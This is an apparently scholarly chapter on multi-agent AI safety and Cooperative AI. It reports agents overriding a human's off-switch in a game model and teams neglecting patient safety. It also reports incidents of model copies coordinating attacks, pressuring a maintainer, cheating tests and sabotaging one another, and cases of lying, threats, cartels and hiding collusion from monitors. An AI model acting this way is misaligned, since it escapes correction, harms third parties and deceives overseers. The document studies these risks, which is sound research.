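The examples so far show that groups of agents can do harm. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) goes further and proves that a safety property can disappear when agents interact. The property is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

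The analysis starts from a 2017 model with one agent and one person. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for the person to approve or block the action. Waiting helps because the person knows whether the action would do good or harm and the agent doesn't, but it can lead to the wrong choice if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent is then corrigible, meaning it waits for the person's decision, when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. It is more willing to wait when it is less certain about the action's value, and less willing when the person makes more mistakes.

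In their two-agent example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can approve or block both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. The table shows what the first agent expects from each choice.

| First agent's choice | If the second launches | If the second waits | If the second scraps its campaign |
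|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Without the other's campaign, each agent prefers to wait, so each is corrigible alone. But if the second agent might run its campaign, the first launches its own, because waiting would let the manager run only the second agent's campaign, which the first expects to lose money. The second agent's best reply is to launch too, since it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. Both agents override the manager, although each would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited.

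The agents and the manager all receive the same real payoff, so the agents aren't rivals and disagree only about what that payoff will be. The proof assumes that they choose at the same time, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues note that communication might let agents agree to wait. The agents in the example are also only just corrigible to begin with, since each prefers waiting by 0.49 to 0.48.

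When the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that are corrigible alone stay corrigible in a group of any size. A small departure from this sum can make them lose corrigibility. With σ and β still at 1, an agent waits if its expected value is at most 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 would wait, but if acting alongside another agent adds a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55 and it acts. Agrawal and colleagues found similar failures under several other ways of combining payoffs. Their results show that group corrigibility is fragile in the model, but not how often real agents would lose it.

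An earlier version of the paper has an example with rival principals, in which two countries use AI systems to respond to a cyber crisis. Each system does best to wait if the other waits (a payoff of 6 rather than 4) and to act if the other acts (3 rather than 2). Fear that the other side will move first can therefore make both act. Agrawal and colleagues offer this as an illustration, outside the model they analyse.

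### Teams in which safety is nobody's job

Experiments with language models have found a more familiar way for a group to become less safe than its members. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, while a missed case was fatal. The models were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would bring the average cost to $1,445.

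In some runs, a single copy of a model did the whole job. In others, nine copies of the same model divided the work, with one as manager and eight as programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single copy. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest on another task.

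Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they saw a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's responsibility. Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help. The most effective remedy was a written safety specification together with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any part of it. This brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. All the agents shared a goal and none was hostile, so better organisation could solve the problem.

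Agents can also do harm by helping each other. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents separate tasks in a shared workspace and found that they often did each other favours outside the intended process. In tasks designed so that a favour could do damage, 43.7% of completed favours harmed a team that wasn't present.

### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

Three incidents have since raised the question outside the laboratory. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes them based on disclosures by the developers and investigators. Anderson is a research strategist at the Foundation, which has argued for years that such incidents would happen.

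In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber-espionage. The group ran several copies of Claude as one system, which carried out work that a single copy should have refused.

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack during a cybersecurity test. The model had pressured a volunteer maintainer of public software to accept malicious code. The institute also found that copies of the model in different test runs had coordinated with each other.

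A day later, OpenAI researchers told a security conference how a group of their agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were trying to get the answers. They coordinated through channels not intended for this purpose, called themselves a "swarm" and used attack methods that other agents had shared. In its written reasoning, one agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

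The espionage campaign is good evidence that a group can lose a safety property, because refusals by individual copies did not stop the system. But people directed it and intended the harm. The agents in the Hugging Face attack acted without such direction, yet it's unclear whether they would have been safe alone. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for the test and was using models less inclined to refuse cyberattacks. Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to find the others' messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Contact with the group seems to have made existing misbehaviour worse, though third-party investigations were still under way when he wrote in late August. In the Mythos 5 case, it isn't clear how much the coordination contributed to the attempted attack.

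It is also unclear how much more agents can do as a group than alone. Anderson thinks the OpenAI agents might have failed without each other's discoveries. But in Anthropic's tests, coordinated groups and single agents discovered similar numbers of software flaws when they processed the same amount of text. Anderson replies that coordination helps more in a real attack than in a search for flaws, partly because many agents can act before the defenders respond.

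Anderson is most worried that copies of one model will go wrong together. If something in a shared workspace leads one copy to misbehave, it may do the same to the others, even if none of them had a harmful goal beforehand. He therefore recommends using models from a different family to monitor agents. However, Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how harmful ideas and behaviour spread between agents in 2026 and, by Anderson's account, found the risks easy to mitigate at present. Anderson suggests that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real group. Other researchers have studied transmission through subtle associations, which he expects to be much harder to filter out.

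### Agents that work for rivals

All three incidents involved copies of one developer's models, which were either being tested by that developer or an institute, or being used by one group of hackers. They therefore support the claim about groups better than the claim that agents will fail to cooperate on behalf of rival principals, which has been central to Cooperative AI since 2020. The two problems may need different remedies, because a company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but nobody can appoint one for two competing companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has a separate chapter on agents under a single organisation's control.

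In an experiment described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic had three copies of the same Claude model each translate the same software into a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, agents tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and some resorted to increasingly aggressive sabotage. According to the trade press article *When AI Agents Clash*, they assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

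The experiment shows how quickly agents can escalate when their instructions clash, even when they are copies of the same model. It is weaker evidence about bargaining, because the software could not be written in three languages at once and the agents therefore had little to trade. They probably should have stopped and asked a person.

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market in which AI agents run competing businesses, gives agents more chances to make deals. In it, Claude often lied, threatened rivals, refused to pay refunds and colluded with competitors in illegal cartels. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in running a business and in resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

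## Whether alignment makes this research unnecessary, and whether the research could do harm

A common objection to Cooperative AI is that researchers should work on alignment instead, and cooperation will follow. Destructive conflict is bad for everyone involved, so on this view AI systems should avoid it without help if they are capable and intent-aligned, meaning they try to do what their principals want. This fits what happened in Vending-Bench Arena, where Anthropic stopped Claude from forming cartels by making an ordinary change to one model's training. A different objection is that the research could do harm, because the skills that serve cooperation also serve collusion, deception and threats.

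### One person and one AI system, or many of each

Relying on alignment is easiest to justify when one person uses one AI system. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that most technical research on catastrophic risk from AI had concentrated on that case. They proposed sorting cases by how many people hand over a task and how many AI systems receive it, counting an institution as one person if it is united enough to act like one.

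| People | AI systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | A seller asks an agent to find a buyer for her bicycle |
| One | Several | A hospital has nine copies of a model build its sepsis software |
| Several | One | A group has the Habermas Machine draft a shared statement |
| Several | Several | The seller's agent haggles with the buyer's agent |

Critch and Krueger expect that the simplest case, in which one party directs one AI system, will not last. Once someone can reliably direct a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its makers may disagree about how to use it. The makers can also earn money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to build their own systems.

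It doesn't follow that researchers must prepare technical solutions in advance, and Critch and Krueger give historical examples on both sides. States signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. In the First World War, armies were slow to adapt their tactics to machine guns and gas, and suffered terrible losses. These examples don't show which outcome is more likely. Critch and Krueger leave the question open and recommend preparing as a precaution.

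### A disaster with no single culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) later described how AI could destroy humanity without any one system being to blame. He focuses on processes that tend to continue to the end no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who leads.

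In his main story, companies adopt software that manages staff so well that it replaces managers and eventually some chief executives. Companies that don't adopt it lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and sell goods so cheaply that nobody can prove in court that the companies do harm. People eventually realise that the companies are pursuing production at the expense of human survival, but by then they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Industry gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

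Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and both versions end the same way. He concludes that fixing or shutting down particular systems might not be enough, and that society may also need to reduce the pressure to compete. One admirer of the post criticized nearly all the stories for assuming that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel.

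### Christiano's reply and Critch's answer

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, replied that aligning each system well would basically prevent the outcomes in such stories. An aligned company would also automate, trade and grow, but it would use the proceeds to benefit its shareholders, who need air and water like everyone else. A company that helped destroy what its shareholders needed to live must have been misaligned. Critch's wording supports this reading, because he describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of their training.

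Christiano also doubted that serving people would put a company at much of a disadvantage. Suppose that owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to reinvestment, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so the share falls by only 31%.

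Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, an automated chief executive begins by consulting its board often. This slows the company down, so the board tells the system to stop, even after it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies kept consulting, but a company that does so alone falls behind. The boards are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and alignment gets worse because they fail to reach a bargain. Christiano considers a system that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants a central example of misalignment. Critch conceded that the boards' trade-off would be less tempting if alignment took fewer resources.

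By the end of their discussion, Critch and Christiano broadly agreed that the world needs both alignment and cooperation, but they disagreed about where an extra researcher would do more good. Critch thought companies already had strong commercial reasons to make AI do what they want. Christiano thought these reasons might not be strong enough, because many customers would be happy with systems that only appeared to work well.

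Christiano's reply is stronger against the story of automated companies than against the danger of war. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the great powers, who could force a slowdown to save their own lives. Another participant imagined two countries with well-meaning military AI systems that are bad at bargaining. Each system persuades its government, in good faith, to commit to automatic retaliation, and a war begins too quickly for anyone to stop it. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to control such weapons should be able to forecast the danger. His reply is reasonable if the system is good at everything, but a government might trust a system with weapons because it excelled at tasks other than forecasting.

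### When work on conflict would still matter

In a 2022 sequence of posts, Jesse Clifton and colleagues set out what must be true for work on AI conflict to be worthwhile. The sequence ends with the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

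In their analysis, technical work specific to conflict can make a difference only if both of these conditions hold:

- Conflict isn't costly by the AI systems' own standards, or they lack the ability to avoid it.
- Intent alignment isn't sufficient to prevent the conflict, or isn't necessary for reducing it.

They consider only conflict that the principals would reject on reflection, since better-designed AI won't stop people who really want a war.

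Conflict isn't costly, in their sense, if no outcome would suit all the AI systems better than fighting. Spite can have this effect. Suppose each of two systems values its own points minus its rival's. If they split 10 points equally, each gets 5 − 5 = 0. If they fight and destroy all the points, each gets 0 − 0 = 0, so neither has a reason to prefer the split. Developers could accidentally encourage spite if they repeatedly kept whichever system scored higher than the others, because this rewards rank.

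AI systems without spite may still be unable to avoid conflict. To do so, they might need to prove their strength or bind themselves to a deal, but letting a rival inspect their code could expose weaknesses. Clifton and colleagues expect such risks to discourage the use of cooperative technology early on, when several AI systems are competing for power. They add that making commitments and disclosures believable may be computationally very hard.

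The bicycle sale shows how alignment might not be enough. Suppose the seller's agent realises that whoever commits first can dictate the price, so it irrevocably commits to accepting no less than £115. At the same moment, the buyer's agent irrevocably commits to paying no more than £85. Both agents were trying to get their principals a good deal, but they have made any deal impossible. The same mistake could lead to war if two countries made it.

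Agents could avoid this by asking their principals before doing anything irreversible. But asking takes time, and the other side may commit first while the agent waits. A principal who relies on the agent's advice may also approve the mistake. The agent could also misunderstand what its principal wants. For example, people often assume that they must lose whatever the other side gains, and an agent trained on their choices could learn to bargain as if that were true.

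On existential risk, *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues more broadly that AI systems loyal to different people inherit those people's conflicts and act too fast for human institutions to resolve them. The post concludes that only democratic procedures can resolve these conflicts, because no AI system has everyone's consent. The point about speed is good, but people could consent to an AI mediator in advance, as the models in *CoopEval* did, if someone could guarantee that it would follow its plan.

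Work on conflict might help even if alignment failed. By not rewarding a system for beating others, developers could make it less likely to become spiteful whatever else it valued, so they wouldn't need to know which unwanted goal it had acquired. They would have to do this before the system learned to behave well just because it was in training. People concerned about s-risks would much prefer a misaligned system without spite to one with it. Clifton and colleagues admit that steering a misaligned system's behaviour in a conflict seems difficult. Claude's improvement in Vending-Bench Arena is encouraging, but it concerns a model that Anthropic could still retrain.

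Even if all this is right, the work might be able to wait. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argued in the 2021 discussion that aligned AI systems could design cooperative ones. Clifton and colleagues partly accept this. They recommend leaving questions that aligned assistants could answer later and concentrating on mistakes that might happen before then. One proposal is a manual to help the people overseeing aligned systems avoid early, irreversible bargaining mistakes.

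### Whether advanced AI would cooperate by default

The "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" is the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. Allan Dafoe coined the name, though he doesn't necessarily believe the hypothesis, and Clifton and colleagues cite it from private correspondence. Present models can't show whether it is true, since newer ones haven't been consistently better at coordinating with strangers.

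If the hypothesis is true, there is less need for research on preventing AI conflict, but AI systems might cooperate against people. In Critch's fastest story, for example, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories, and they avoid conflict by dividing the planet into three sectors, a deal that works well for them but is disastrous for humanity.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) doubt that greater capability will lead to cooperation. Four of the five researchers have posts at Google DeepMind, and two, Natasha Jaques and Joel Leibo, advise the Foundation, so this is an insiders' view. They call an AI system solipsistic if its developers build it as though nobody will react to what it does.

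In the standard mathematical model of a single learner, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. This probability doesn't depend on the learner's overall strategy, π. Once people and other AI systems respond to that strategy, the probability does depend on it and becomes P_π(s′|s,a). A strategy that did well in training may then fail, and others have more reason to change the old patterns if the strategy exploits them aggressively.

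Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people can't get a meal, even though every system has done its job.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a superintelligence might not be able to predict such reactions, because its arrival would create unprecedented situations and people would change their behaviour once they knew it was predicting them. There would also be too many possible combinations of responses to model. Even if it could predict them all, people might not accept decisions in which they had no say.

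These are good reasons to think its predictions would be incomplete, but cooperation doesn't require complete predictions. People deal with unfamiliar situations by talking and making provisional agreements, and an advanced AI system could learn to do the same. Diners who foresaw the empty tables might also want a rule against phantom bookings, and aligned assistants could point this out. But one diner's assistant can't impose that rule on everyone else. So even if aligning each assistant with its diner makes cooperation easier, the diners still have a cooperation problem to solve.

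Trivedi and colleagues also doubt that competition will eliminate uncooperative systems. Competition can do this when the same partners meet repeatedly and can recognise one another. But AI systems often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or hide who is responsible.

Other researchers still put alignment first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable, far-sighted AGI would confront humans unless strong alignment or institutions prevented it. That is a reason to think alignment is important, but the analysis leaves out cases with several AGIs, so it can't show that alignment would be enough.

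### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Dafoe and colleagues discussed possible harms from their programme in the 2020 paper. Better cooperation can hurt those it excludes, as when companies fix prices or criminals use online reputation systems to trade with each other. Cooperative skills can also help with coercion. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that can make believable promises may also be able to make believable threats. Cooperation often depends on coercion and competition. A contract works partly because it lets each side punish the other for breaking it, and rivalry between groups can teach the members of each group to cooperate with one another. Developers may therefore find it hard to train cooperative skills without also training coercive and competitive ones.

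The paper still hypothesises that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill will tend to leave society better off. One argument is that cooperation directly benefits participants, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. But secondary effects can be larger. Suppose competing sellers charge £10 for something that costs them £10 to supply, and 100 people buy it. The sellers then agree to charge £12, and 20 people stop buying. The sellers gain £160, and the remaining 80 buyers lose £160. The other 20 lose whatever the purchase was worth to them above £10, so buyers lose more in total than the sellers gain. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on the social context and call for more research on it.

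They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both improve, while gains in cooperative skill add up. The argument is strongest when the opponents are equally matched. A company with a much better bargaining agent than its customers could still take advantage of them. For destructive abilities, they rely on deterrence and say that nuclear weapons have not brought more destruction, but a single failure of deterrence could be catastrophic.

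Their historical argument is that larger cooperative groups have done better than smaller parasitic ones, from single cells joining into organisms to tribes forming cities and states. But states have also grown by conquering their neighbours, so a group's success doesn't show that everyone benefited. The hypothesis may be correct, but it depends heavily on the skills being widely shared, and research alone can't ensure that.

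### Whether developers can separate the skills

The Cooperative AI Foundation responds to these dangers by preferring research that advances cooperation faster than deception or threats, a policy it calls differential progress. It defines cooperative skills as those that raise welfare in a wide range of settings. Because the policy concerns relative progress, a project could satisfy it and still make agents better at threatening people. Grantmakers also have to judge how people will use a skill, perhaps years later. The exclusions in the 2026 funding call are stricter than this policy.

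Dafoe and colleagues suggested several tools that might favour cooperation over coercion. An agent can ignore messages that take no effort or resources to send if listening doesn't help it. Reputation systems and hardware that verifies a machine's observations may help honest agents more than liars. Contracts may also help because they require the consent of everyone they bind, whereas an agent can commit to a threat without anyone else's consent.

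Tools such as program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements mainly protect the people who use them. They do less for outsiders, who can be harmed by an agreement that every party accepts, as customers are by a cartel. Two pricing programs could use program equilibrium to keep prices high, and a safe Pareto improvement protects only the principals. Research that reduces coercion between the parties could therefore make collusion against others easier.

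The Hugging Face attack suggests that training for teamwork can have a similar side effect. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes its agents deferred to other agents partly because it had trained them to work under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others. A tendency to accept work from other agents is useful in an ordinary team, but here it may have made the agents readier to join an attack. Anderson doesn't report a test comparing agents with and without this training, so its effect is uncertain.

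Claude models also coordinated without permission in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains them in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed. He would be less worried if the training explained most of the behaviour than if agents had learned that coordinating is useful for tasks in general.

Other ways of training agents together carry different risks. If developers reward each agent according to its contribution, agents may exaggerate what they did or hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. Training agents to resist exploitation may make them more attached to their current goals and harder for people to correct. If a monitor penalises collusion, agents could learn to hide it.

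Controlling when agents use cooperative skills may be easier than separating good skills from bad ones. For example, developers could train an agent to accept tasks only from teammates its principal has approved. An agent that followed this rule would ignore strangers on a hidden message board who asked it to join an attack. But the rule wouldn't stop two companies' pricing agents from colluding if both companies wanted them to.
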